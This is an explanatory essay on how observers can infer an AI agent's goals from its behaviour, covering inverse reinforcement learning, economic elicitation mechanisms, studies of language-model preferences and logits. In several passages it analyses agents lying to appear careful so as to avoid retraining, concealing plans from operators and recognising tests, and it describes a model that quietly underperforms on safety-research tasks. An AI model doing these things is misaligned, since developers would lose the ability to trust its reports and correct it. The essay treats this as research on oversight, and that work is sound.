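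They also found an exception, which arises when part of the environment, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else in it, including the agent's actions. In that case, the full reward can't be identified however many agents are observed. For example, an agent might prefer a rising stock market, but as long as it can't influence the market, it gets the same benefit whatever it does, so an observer can't learn this preference from its choices. The preference would affect its choices only once the agent gained the power to move the market, and the observer would have no earlier behaviour to learn it from.

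Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many environments an observer needs if it can design them freely. For d states and a precision of ε, the answer grows only with log(d/ε). Their method assumes that rewards depend only on the state and works in two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each environment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.
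2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the remaining range is small enough.

The second stage applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to all the states in parallel. With 1,000 states, about 27 environments would determine every reward to within a hundredth of the difference between the worst and best rewards. But the calculation assumes that the agent never makes mistakes and that the observer learns what the agent would do in every state.

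Amin and Singh also simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes, where one location had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had an average worst error above 5. An agent that takes the shortest route to the most rewarding location may also like a place it passes on the way, and an observer can find out only by watching it in a different maze.

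All of these remedies require observing the agent, or another with the same rewards, in a different environment. Occasionally one run may contain a suitable change. If a coding agent loses access to a tool halfway through, the periods before and after the loss are two environments, provided that its goal stayed the same and it understood what had changed. The observer can't count on such a change, and might have to run copies of the system in a second environment.

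Without a second environment, the observer has to assume that only certain kinds of reward are possible. Suppose the coding agent's reward depends only on whether it is working or checking, and not on what it does next. Then exactly one reward fits, in which checking is worth 1.54 less per step than working. This assumption is partly testable, because no reward of this kind would have fitted the agent's behaviour if it had gone back to work from checking only half the time.

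### What one run leaves out

So far the observer has known the agent's policy exactly. The observer can also estimate the policy from one run by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. Cao and colleagues note that these estimates converge on the true policy if the run continues indefinitely and every state keeps recurring. For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, the observer needs many runs.

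After an irreversible action, an agent cannot return to the state in which it chose that action. If it deletes a database, for example, the record contains only one visit to that state and one deletion. Estimating probabilities by counting then gives 100% for deleting and 0% for asking the user first. The formula takes the logarithm of these probabilities, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so it would make asking infinitely bad, which is not a sensible conclusion.

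Most states never occur in a single run. If 20 files can each be present or absent, there are about a million possible states, and a run of 1,000 steps visits fewer than 0.1% of them. Amin and Singh point out that such a run reveals only part of the policy. A reward remains possible if it fits the recorded actions and *some* way of completing the policy. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, in *Offline Inverse RL*, describe a recent approach that estimates the set of rewards consistent with the data and leaves choosing one for later. That set may be very large after a single run.

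Observers usually reduce the number of values they must estimate by describing states with a few features. The Gradient gives the example of recording a car's average speed instead of its position at every moment. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features, and the observer has to estimate only the weights. For a coding agent, the features might be tasks finished, files lost and questions asked. A run of a thousand commands may contain dozens of decisions about whether to ask before overwriting a file, and each provides evidence about the same weights. But if the only relevant feature is the number of files lost, the observer has assumed that losing a company's customer records is no worse than losing a scratch file.

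### Separating goals from irrationality

These methods also assume that the agent pursues its reward reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward can be paired with some planner that produces that behaviour, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

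An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they describe three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
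- The agent has no goals, and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

Suppose a sensible account of an agent's goals and biases takes 10,000 lines of code. That code can compute the agent's behaviour, so a few extra lines can turn it into any of the absurd explanations, which are therefore never much longer than the sensible one. They could be much shorter, because a sensible account has to specify details that the behaviour doesn't settle, such as which actions count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to expect the absurd explanations to be shorter, but state this as a conjecture.

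The sensible account also has an opposite that is almost exactly as simple. In the opposite account, every reward has its sign reversed, and the planner reverses it back before choosing. If the original agent wants to keep a company's data and is fairly good at doing so, the opposite agent wants to destroy the data and is as bad at that as the original is good at keeping it. The two agents behave identically in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish them.

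The argument may prove too much, because it would also seem to apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining general laws with starting conditions, and they could hide the starting conditions inside the laws without making the whole theory much longer, yet they still separate the two successfully. They may, however, also rely on more than overall simplicity, for instance by expecting the same laws to apply to many different starting conditions.

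Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Quite modest assumptions rule out the worst explanations. If we assume that an agent's actions serve its goals more often than they frustrate them, we can reject the mirror-image explanation, in which the agent has the opposite goals and always acts against them. If we also assume that rewards depend on a few features of outcomes, we can usually reject the explanation that the agent is rewarded for whatever it does.

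The logit rule makes the first of these assumptions and also treats every mistake as random, so it does not allow for systematic ones, such as repeatedly mistaking live databases for test copies. Evans and colleagues used a more flexible model that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together from a sequence of actions. They found that a few actions often fit several combinations of the three, and that people shown the same actions offered a similar range of explanations. The model needs a list of possible biases, which decades of psychology can provide for people but not for a new AI system.

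Goals are also harder to infer when an agent knows someone is watching. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) shows that if people care about what an observer infers from their choices, any behaviour is consistent with any preferences over the options themselves. The preferences become testable again if we assume that the concern for privacy simply adds to the value of each option. A monitored AI agent might have its own reasons to influence what its developer infers.

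Information about how the agent reaches its decisions can also help identify its goals. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and so which goal explains her call. This requires knowing what the variables in the procedure represent, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

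### Inferring preferences from one state of the world

Sometimes the observer sees only the result of a run. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) showed that the result alone can reveal preferences. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a fragile vase on the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact, although Alice has been moving around the room for some time. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she does care and walks around it.

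For each candidate reward, the method calculates how likely Alice would have been to produce each history that could have led to the present state, and adds up these probabilities. It then selects the reward that makes the present state most likely, after weighting by a prior. Suppose a careless person has a 10% chance of breaking the vase at each step and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. After 20 steps, the vase survives with probability 0.12 if Alice is careless and 0.98 if she is careful, so finding it intact favours the careful explanation by about 8 to 1. After a single step, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1. The robot learns nothing about whether Alice likes walking on carpets, because the room would look the same either way.

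Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. In one, it inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and the robot then picked more. In another, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot correctly learned to keep the train powered, but it also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because wanting a running train and wanting fewer batteries would have left almost the same evidence.

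The inference depends on what the robot assumes about the past. It must know how the world works to distinguish what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway. Researchers must also specify the relevant features, how noisily Alice chooses, and how long she has been acting. If the robot assumes that Alice had 100 steps when she had far fewer, it will take two apples as evidence that she barely wanted any.

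The robot's inference also depends on what Alice had the opportunity to do. In one test, the vase stood far from any route she would have taken from her known starting point, so the robot inferred that she was indifferent to it and broke it. When the robot didn't know where she had started, it considered routes that passed the vase and avoided breaking it.

An observer could apply the same reasoning to an AI agent. If a company's files are intact after an agent has issued a thousand commands, that is some evidence that the agent avoids destroying files, but only if it could have destroyed them and knew what its commands would do. A live database that the agent could never reach is like the distant vase, and its survival is no evidence of what the agent would do with access.

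## Asking many questions and carrying out one

An observer can ask an agent what it would do with access to a live database, but if the answer has no consequences, the agent loses nothing by giving a false or careless one. Experimental economists have several ways to ask many questions while letting only one answer take effect, so the experimenter has to bring about only one outcome. Since any answer could be the one that takes effect, the subject has a reason to answer every question truthfully.

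### Paying for one answer

Carrying out every choice can distort the answers. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods* recounts an example that the statistician Leonard Savage gave in 1954. A hot man would most like a swim, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once he has chosen the swim and is entitled to it, offering him a shower or a beer won't show how he ranks those two on their own, because he is now choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. After a swim he may prefer the beer, even though he would otherwise have preferred the shower.

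Healy also describes a game in which two players win $1 each if their moves match, and one of them wins another $1 for correctly guessing the other's move. If this player guesses honestly, the move and the guess are either both right or both wrong, so the player wins $2 or nothing. Guessing the opposite guarantees the player $1. An observer who rewards an AI agent separately for making a decision and for reporting the probability behind it lets the agent hedge in the same way.

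Savage's solution, which he credited to W. Allen Wallis, was asking the man to rank all three options, then drawing two at random and giving him the one he ranked higher. This is an early version of the *random incentive method*, in which an experimenter asks many choice questions and carries out one picked at random.

Suppose an agent answers six questions and a die decides which answer is carried out. If the agent lies only on question 2, the lie matters only if the die shows 2, and then the agent gets an option it likes less. Honest answers therefore do at least as well on every roll and better on one. This argument assumes that the agent prefers one plan to another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, and sometimes better. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) call this assumption *monotonicity* in *Incentives in Experiments*. They prove that if we assume only this, carrying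 out one randomly chosen answer is essentially the only method that makes honesty the agent's best policy. Carrying out every answer works if the agent always prefers getting its favourite from each question to any other combination, which isn't true of the hot man.

Savage noted two further requirements. The man must think that every pair has some chance of being drawn, and his preference between two options must not depend on what else is on the list.

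Monotonicity is weaker than expected utility theory, but it conflicts with some departures from that theory. Economists say an agent satisfies *reduction* if it cares only about the overall probability of each final outcome, and not about whether chance operates in one stage or two. Healy points out that reduction and monotonicity together imply von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. An agent that satisfies reduction but violates independence therefore violates monotonicity, and may do better by lying.

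Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt, in *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, construct such an agent. It values x dollars at √x, and it raises the probability of getting more than any given amount to the power 0.9 before using it as a weight. Offered $30 for certain or an even chance of $100 or nothing, it compares

√30 ≈ 5.48 with 0.5^0.9 × √100 ≈ 5.36,

and takes the $30. Now ask it the same question twice and let a coin decide which answer counts. Two honest answers guarantee $30, still worth 5.48. If the agent takes the gamble once, it has a quarter chance of $100, a half chance of $30 and a quarter chance of nothing. It values this mixture at

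0.75^0.9 × √30 + 0.25^0.9 × (√100 − √30) ≈ 5.53,

so it gives one false answer. An expected-utility maximiser would value the mixture at the average of its two parts and could gain nothing this way.

The troublesome combination of attitudes may be rare in people. Healy cites a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy in which only 1% of subjects satisfied reduction while also treating known and unknown odds differently, a related departure from expected utility theory. We can't tell from this result how common the troublesome combination is among language models.

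### Stating a price

The random incentive method needs many questions to find a point of indifference. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which dates from 1964, asks for the point directly. It has three steps:

1. The agent states the lowest price at which it would give up an item.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random.
3. If the drawn price is below the stated one, the agent keeps the item. Otherwise it gets the drawn price instead.

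Suppose the item is worth $6 to the agent. If the agent states a minimum price of $8 and the drawn offer is $7, it keeps a $6 item when it could have had $7. If it states $4 and the offer is $5, it gets $5 for an item worth $6. Stating $6 avoids both mistakes. The stated price affects only whether the item sells, not how much the agent receives for it. In effect, the agent answers a long list of questions of the form "the item or $5?", and the experimenter carries out one of the answers.

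The mechanism can fail when the item is itself a gamble, because the random price adds a second stage of chance. Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, showed that many experiments of this kind recover the true value of a gamble if and only if the subject maximises expected utility. Healy explains that their proof also assumes reduction, meaning that the subject values a two-stage gamble the same as a one-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities.

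For example, Cox and colleagues' imaginary agent gives the even chance of $100 a value of 5.36, the same value it gives about $28.70 in cash, so its honest price is about $28.70. But if the experimenter draws prices uniformly between $0 and $100, calculating the overall odds shows that the agent does best by stating about $26.50. It would therefore choose the gamble over $28 in a direct choice but state a price below $28 for it.

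Psychologists and economists had found people doing something similar since 1971, choosing one gamble over another and then putting a higher price on the one they had rejected. This looked like a failure of transitivity, but Karni and Safra showed that such *preference reversals* are also consistent with transitive preferences that violate independence. If an AI system's prices and choices disagree, an observer therefore shouldn't conclude at once that it has no stable ranking, because the pricing method may have introduced the disagreement.

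### Giving instructions in advance

In the 1960s the economist Reinhard Selten proposed the *strategy method*, in which subjects say what they would do in every situation that could arise in a game. The experimenter then runs the game and applies their answers for the situation that occurs.

Healy's example is a small ultimatum game. One player can offer to split $10 equally or to keep $9 and give $1, and the other can reject the unequal split, leaving both with nothing. The second player decides in advance whether to accept the $1. If the first player offers an equal split, the experimenter still learns how the second would have responded to the unequal one, which they could not have observed if the second player had waited for the offer.

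Answering honestly is the subject's best choice here for the same reason as with the die, except that the situation that arises determines which answer is carried out. This requires the subject to think that each situation might occur, and to want the same thing in advance as it would at the time. The plan also has to stay secret until the other player has moved. Otherwise, the second player might threaten to reject $1 to get a better offer, even though they would accept it.

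An operator could ask a coding agent, before it starts work, what it will do if it finds a test database, a live one with backups, or a live one without. One job yields three answers, including some about situations that never arise. But the answers bind the agent only if the operator enforces them. An agent that might lose its instructions halfway through may not follow its own plan, so its answers would only be predictions of what it will do.

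All these methods are vulnerable if earlier answers influence later questions. For example, the agent from the first section gives Loss a utility of 0, Stop 0.9 and Finish 1. An observer offers it gambles between Finish and Loss, raising the chance of Finish after each refusal and lowering it after each acceptance, so that each answer halves the remaining range of possible utilities for Stop. After seven offers, the observer picks one of the agent's answers at random and carries it out.

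| | Chances of success offered | Gambles accepted | Average utility | Observer's estimate for Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 0.50, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94, 0.91, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.94 and 0.91 | 0.906 | 0.90 |
| One lie, at 0.94 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94, 0.97, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.97, 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.924 | 0.94 |

If the agent refuses one gamble it would have liked, it gets better offers afterwards, and the observer concludes that it is more cautious than it really is. The agent has to know or guess how the procedure works to do this, but a language model may have learned about such procedures from its training data.

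*Prince* (Johnson, Baillon and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by fixing the real choice before asking any questions. The experimenter can put it in a sealed envelope, and the subject gives instructions for dealing with whatever is inside, such as "take the gamble if the chance of success is at least 0.9". No answer can improve an offer that is already in the envelope. If an agent whose true threshold is 0.9 states 0.95 instead, the envelope may contain an offer of 0.93, and the agent will get Stop, which it values less than that gamble.

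Johnson and colleagues describe the method as easier to understand than the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, and report that it outperforms a classical version of the random incentive method. The subject must trust that nobody will change the envelope, and the method works best if the subject thinks of the contents as a fact to prepare for. The contents are as uncertain as a future draw to an agent that doesn't know them, so an agent that combines all the odds into a single gamble could still have a reason to misreport.

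### Whether people answer as if there were only one question

If these methods work as intended, people should answer a question the same way whether it is one of many or the only one. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *On the Validity of the Random Lottery Incentive System*, ran three experiments comparing the random incentive method with designs in which each person faced a single real choice. The differences they observed were not significant, and they attributed them to sampling variation.

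Cox and colleagues later found large differences between the choices of people who were asked one question and those who were asked several. They used five pairs of lotteries, each with a safer and a riskier option. They gave 231 people one pair each and carried out every choice. In other groups of 40, each person chose from all five pairs and received the result of one choice, picked at random.

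| How people answered | Chose the safer option |
|---|---|
| One question only | 28.6% |
| Five questions, each shown only when its turn came | 44.5% |
| Five questions, all shown in advance | 38.5% |
| Five questions, with each lottery played before the next question | 25.0% |

The gap was wider for some pairs. When people chose between a certain $6 and an 80% chance of $10, about 16% of those asked a single question took the $6, compared with 45% and 50% in the two groups that played no lottery until the end.

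Part of the effect appeared on the first question. People who saw questions one at a time started with the same question as someone in the single-question group, and differed only in knowing that more would follow and that one would count. They were still about 27 percentage points more likely to choose the safer option. Cox and colleagues suggest that not knowing what was coming made them more cautious. People who had seen all five pairs in advance did not differ significantly from the single-question group on their first question, but did by their last.

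These results don't show whether the random payment is the cause. Healy points out that extra questions can change how people see a choice, even if the payment method gives them no reason to lie. Cox and colleagues have evidence of this from another 77 people, who answered four hypothetical questions and then one that they knew would count. There was no random selection, yet 35% chose the safer option, compared with 23.4% of people who saw only one of the same pairs. Healy recommends a cleaner test that shows everyone the same questions and varies only which answers might take effect.

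Separating the questions may also help. In *Separated Decisions*, Brown and Healy tested the random incentive method with the kind of price list that economists use to measure attitudes to risk. They found that answering honestly was again in subjects' interest when they saw the choices separately. An experimenter can easily do this with a language model by asking each question in a new conversation. The other questions can then influence the model only through any description of them in the prompt.

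### Options that nobody would carry out

A question gives the agent a real incentive only if the agent believes someone might carry out its answer. So an observer who asks about deleting a company's only copy of its customer records must be willing to delete them, or the question is hypothetical. Making it very unlikely that the answer will be carried out reduces the expected damage, but some catastrophes are too large to risk at any probability.

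A small chance also weakens the incentive. Suppose an agent prefers deleting some data to keeping it by 10 units of utility, but gains b units from appearing careful. If the observer will carry out one of n answers, each with equal probability, a false answer costs the agent 10/n on average. It will lie whenever

b > 10 / n.

The benefit of looking careful must exceed 10 if there is a single question, but only 0.01 if there are 1,000. An AI system that expects its developer to retrain it for a wrong answer could easily have that much at stake.

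The observer could bluff, since the incentive depends on what the agent believes. But a capable agent may treat the question as a test, reasoning that no laboratory would destroy the records. Systems that learn about earlier bluffs would also have less reason to believe later promises, including true ones.

The strategy method lets the observer ask about a dangerous decision that may really arise, but the agent may not answer truthfully. A responsible operator who heard that the agent planned to delete the only copy would stop it. If the agent expects this, it has little reason to answer truthfully and some reason to conceal the plan. So these methods can measure preferences over outcomes that the operator is prepared to allow, and the observer has to extrapolate from those to the agent's preferences over other outcomes.

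### Whether anything is at stake for a language model

Economics experiments usually motivate people with money, but it is less clear what would motivate a language model to answer carefully. An experimenter could promise to donate to the charity the model picks, but the model normally gets no evidence of the donation, and the promise is only text in its prompt.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers a series of choices between two tasks, and the models had to do whichever task they picked in the same conversation. Every choice took effect, unlike in the random incentive method, which carries out only one.

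In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had each model choose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the tasks compared needed equally long answers, so a general preference for writing less wouldn't explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models.

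In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They most often chose questions that Wang and colleagues had designed to elicit the kind of writing models produce when free to write anything, mostly contemplative essays. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. Other things being equal, the odds of choosing such a question were about one-sixth as high. Wang and colleagues call this *covert sycophancy*, because the model avoids the unwelcome truth without flattering anyone.

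A third experiment used professional tasks from 44 occupations. Models favoured technical and scientific work and tended to avoid real estate. To save money, the researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens (short pieces of text) without telling the models, so the incentive relied on a harmless version of the bluff described above.

These choices are revealed preferences in Thoma's sense, since the models selected one activity over another. The choices also followed patterns that often held across models. Wang and colleagues argue that recognising the test would matter less here than in most evaluations, because a model that recognises it still has to do the work, and there is no obviously right answer to guess. An option's position still affected the choices a good deal. In the question experiment, six of the 20 models favoured one position so strongly that they would pick it at least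 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive.

It is harder to say whether having to do the work gave the models a reason to choose carefully. A person who dislikes sorting words will be bored for ten minutes if they choose the longer list, whereas a model will produce a longer answer, and we don't know whether this matters to it. Comparing these choices with answers to the same questions when no work followed would show whether the requirement made a difference. Even if it did, the model might be responding to a learned association between certain prompts and answers. For example, the models could have chosen the contemplative questions often simply because they tend towards text to which they already assign a high probability.

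Zhou and Ackerman tested motivation more directly by offering models outcomes they had ranked. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome, one from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models then judged which piece was better, without knowing which outcome the writer had seen.

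| What changed in the prompt | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't change that, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models weren't already writing as well as they could, because direct appeals improved their essays. They also took some notice of the promised outcomes, because their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals from the comparison.

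This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't work as incentives for these models on these tasks. It doesn't show that the models have no preferences about the outcomes. They may not have believed in the sponsor, who didn't exist. They may also never have learned to write a better essay to get an outcome they want, even if they would choose that outcome when given the option. The random incentive method requires only that a model choose. But if a promised outcome has no effect on how well a model works, we shouldn't assume that promising to carry out one of its answers will make those answers more honest. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions with and without the promise.

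The harmful outcomes suggest that a model may respond more to what it objects to than to what it ranks highly. An objection could also affect a model's ordinary work. For example, a model might complete fewer of the same coding tasks when the prompt describes them as safety research, without saying that it was doing worse.

Nobody would have offered this model a reward or asked what it preferred, so the questions couldn't have caused the drop. An aversion to the work would be a plausible explanation, but training might instead have taught the model to perform poorly in response to certain cues without giving it any broader goal. The drop also wouldn't show that the model opposed safety research in general.

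The example also shows a weakness in using work as the incentive. A model that can do a task badly without anyone noticing gives up little by choosing it. If it picks the longer of two lists to sort and then sorts carelessly, an observer who records only the choice may conclude that it doesn't mind the extra work. The observer would also need to check the sorting.

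## Reading the strength of a preference inside one decision

The time a person takes to decide can help show whether the decision was close, which the choice alone can't. The scores a language model computes for every possible answer before it gives one can help in the same way.

### How long people take

Suppose Anne and Bob can each have $25 today or $40 in two weeks. Both choose to wait, but Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) use this example to argue that Anne is probably more patient. People tend to take longer when they like two options about equally. A common explanation is that the brain gathers noisy evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead. When the options are close in value, the lead goes back and forth, so the choice takes longer and the worse option sometimes wins.

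Konovalov and Krajbich tested whether the response time on a single question reveals anything about a person's preferences. They offered 61 people a coin toss that would win $12 or lose $7.50. Someone who gives losses 1.6 times as much weight as gains would be indifferent to this offer. The 44 people who refused presumably gave losses more weight than that, but their refusals didn't show how much more. Those who took longer to refuse tended to be less averse to losses, as measured by all 30 of their choices in the experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation was similar among the 17 people who accepted, but that group was too small to give a reliable result.

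A correlation of 0.43 leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person, since Bob may just be a slow reader. The method also ranks people against each other, so if Bob were the only person to answer, an observer wouldn't know whether 10 seconds was slow. Individual differences matter less for averages, and Christopher Chabris and colleagues found that response times alone gave almost the same estimates of people's discount rates as their choices did.

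Response times can also suggest whether someone would make the same choice again. In another of the experiments that Konovalov and Krajbich analysed, people faced the same gambles twice. The choices they later reversed had taken about 2.4 seconds the first time, compared with 1.4 seconds for the choices they repeated. But these were quick decisions, and when someone spends a week on an important one, the delay may reflect careful thought instead of near-indifference.

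With many choices, response times can also correct a mistake that choices alone would hide. The logit choice rule assumes symmetric noise, so the option an agent picks more often must be the one it prefers. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, show what happens without an assumption of this kind. Suppose an agent's utilities fluctuate, so that B is better than A by 1 on 60 occasions out of 100, and A is better than B by 2 on the other 40. The agent picks B more often, but the average difference favours A:

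0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.

If larger differences produce quicker choices, the agent will pick A quickly and B slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A has at least as high an average utility as B if, for every time t,

p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t),

where p is the share of choices that went to A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the proportions of A choices and B choices that took no longer than t. This means that A must be level or ahead whatever deadline we set. The agent meets a short deadline only when the difference in utility is large, so the condition ensures that large differences in A's favour are at least as common as equally large ones in B's favour. In the example, A leads by 40 to 0 at a short deadline but trails by 40 to 60 at a long one. Neither option meets the condition, so the observer draws no conclusion, instead of wrongly concluding that the agent prefers B.

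The proof uses the whole distribution of response times for each option, which a single decision can't provide. Response times are less useful for language models, because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether the choice is easy or hard. But researchers can look directly at the scores that determine a model's answer.

### From logits to odds

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a *logit*, or score, for every token it could produce. It then turns the logits into probabilities and normally draws a token at random. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this procedure is mathematically the same as the logit choice rule, with logits in place of utilities. If z(A) and z(B) are the logits for answers A and B, and τ is the temperature, then

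P(A) / P(B) = e^((z(A) − z(B)) / τ).

The observer can read the logits directly, and the only noise comes from the random draw, whose form the observer knows. In a study of people, the observer has to estimate the utilities from many choices and make assumptions about the noise.

Suppose a model has to choose between two investments by answering A or B. Investment A has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%. Investment B has a higher expected return, 12%, but is riskier, with a standard deviation of 30%. The logits are 14.0 for A and 15.2 for B, and we can ignore other tokens. At temperature 1, the odds of choosing B are e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, so its probability is 77%. At temperature 0.5, the odds are e^2.4, or about 11 to 1, and the probability is 92%. Adding 10 to both logits would change neither probability.

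An observer who saw only the model's answers would need about 1,000 of them to estimate the 77% to within 3 percentage points. The logits give the exact figure after one *forward pass*, which is a single run of the network. Even if the model had answered A by chance, the logits would show that it leaned towards B.

An option's position can affect its logit, so Buchanan and Foster presented each pair of investments in both orders. Suppose the riskier investment's logit is 1.2 higher than the safer one's when it comes second, as above, and 2.8 higher when it comes first. The average, 2.0, measures how strongly the model favours the riskier investment, and the 0.8 difference between the average and either order is the effect of position. This correction requires a second forward pass on a question that wasn't part of the original decision, but nobody has to act on the answer.

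### What the logits showed in twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models, whose logits anyone can read, and five closed ones. For the closed models they mostly had to estimate the probabilities by asking each question 20 to 50 times. The models chose between investments with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Buchanan and Foster then fitted the utility function

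V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk.

All twelve models were risk averse, but to different degrees. In the example above, the riskier investment offers 6 percentage points more return, and its term in brackets is 908 higher, so a model should prefer the riskier investment if β is below 6/908, or about 0.0066. According to the fitted formula, Qwen 3 14B (β = 0.0033) would choose it about 87% of the time, and Ministral 3 8B (β = 0.0114) about 40% of the time.

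The table gives the results for six of the models. The third column shows how much the difference in logits grows when the difference in V grows by 1. The last two columns are scores from 0 to 1, where 1 means the irrelevant feature had no effect.

| Model | Risk aversion (β) | Logit difference per unit of V | Treats identical options equally | Ignores a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
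| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 1.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The same difference in logits can reflect very different strengths of preference. If we hold the risk term fixed, a difference of 1.2 corresponds to about 0.8 percentage points of expected return for Gemma 4 and about 31 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The logits behind one decision therefore show how likely the model was to choose each option, but an observer needs other decisions to work out how strong the preference was.

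A large difference in logits doesn't guarantee that the model had a preference between the options. When both options were the same investment, Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put almost all their probability on one label, which would look like a very strong preference from the logits alone. Most of the open-weight models favoured the first position, although Gemma 4 favoured the second.

Position mattered less when the model had a good reason to prefer one option. Across the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same position after they swapped the investments. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one investment had a higher return and lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that involved a trade-off, and in 42% of those where the fitted utilities were equal.

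Adding a third investment worse than both of the others should not change the odds between those two. Within a single prompt, the third option can't affect those odds, because they depend only on the other two options' logits. But adding it changes the text that the model reads, which can change all the logits. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12, which was Gemma 4's average, would mean that the odds between the original two options had changed about fifteenfold.

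Llama 3.1 8B has the best scores in the last two columns, partly because its logits respond weakly to everything. Its average position effect in the main set of questions was only 0.17, but on its own scale that equals about 4.5 percentage points of return. Its attitude to risk also depended heavily on wording. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same choices in a more compact layout, Llama's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three versions of the prompt.

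Still, the models did respond systematically to return and risk. They always favoured an investment that was better in both respects, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. Buchanan and Foster checked whether their method could recover known preferences by training two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. Their estimates on new questions were 0.00009 and 0.0046. The test was fairly easy, because the training had pushed the logits towards the same formula that Buchanan and Foster used to estimate β.

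### Decisions that take more than one token

The method works for one-token answers because all the randomness in the decision comes from a single draw. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, it draws hundreds or thousands of tokens, and any of them can affect the result. By the time it writes the final letter, it has usually stated its conclusion, so the logits for that letter mostly show that the model is following what it has just written.

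Suppose 70% of a model's possible lines of reasoning conclude in favour of B and 30% in favour of A, and the final letter agrees with the conclusion 99.9% of the time. An observer who reads the logits at the end of one run that favours B will find a difference of about 6.9, which suggests near-certainty. But the model's overall probability of choosing B is

0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.001 ≈ 0.70,

which corresponds to a difference of only 0.85. To find that probability, the observer would have to generate the reasoning many times, which is the repetition that reading the logits was supposed to avoid. The reasoning may be useful evidence about what happened in a particular run, but it doesn't show how often other runs would have ended differently.

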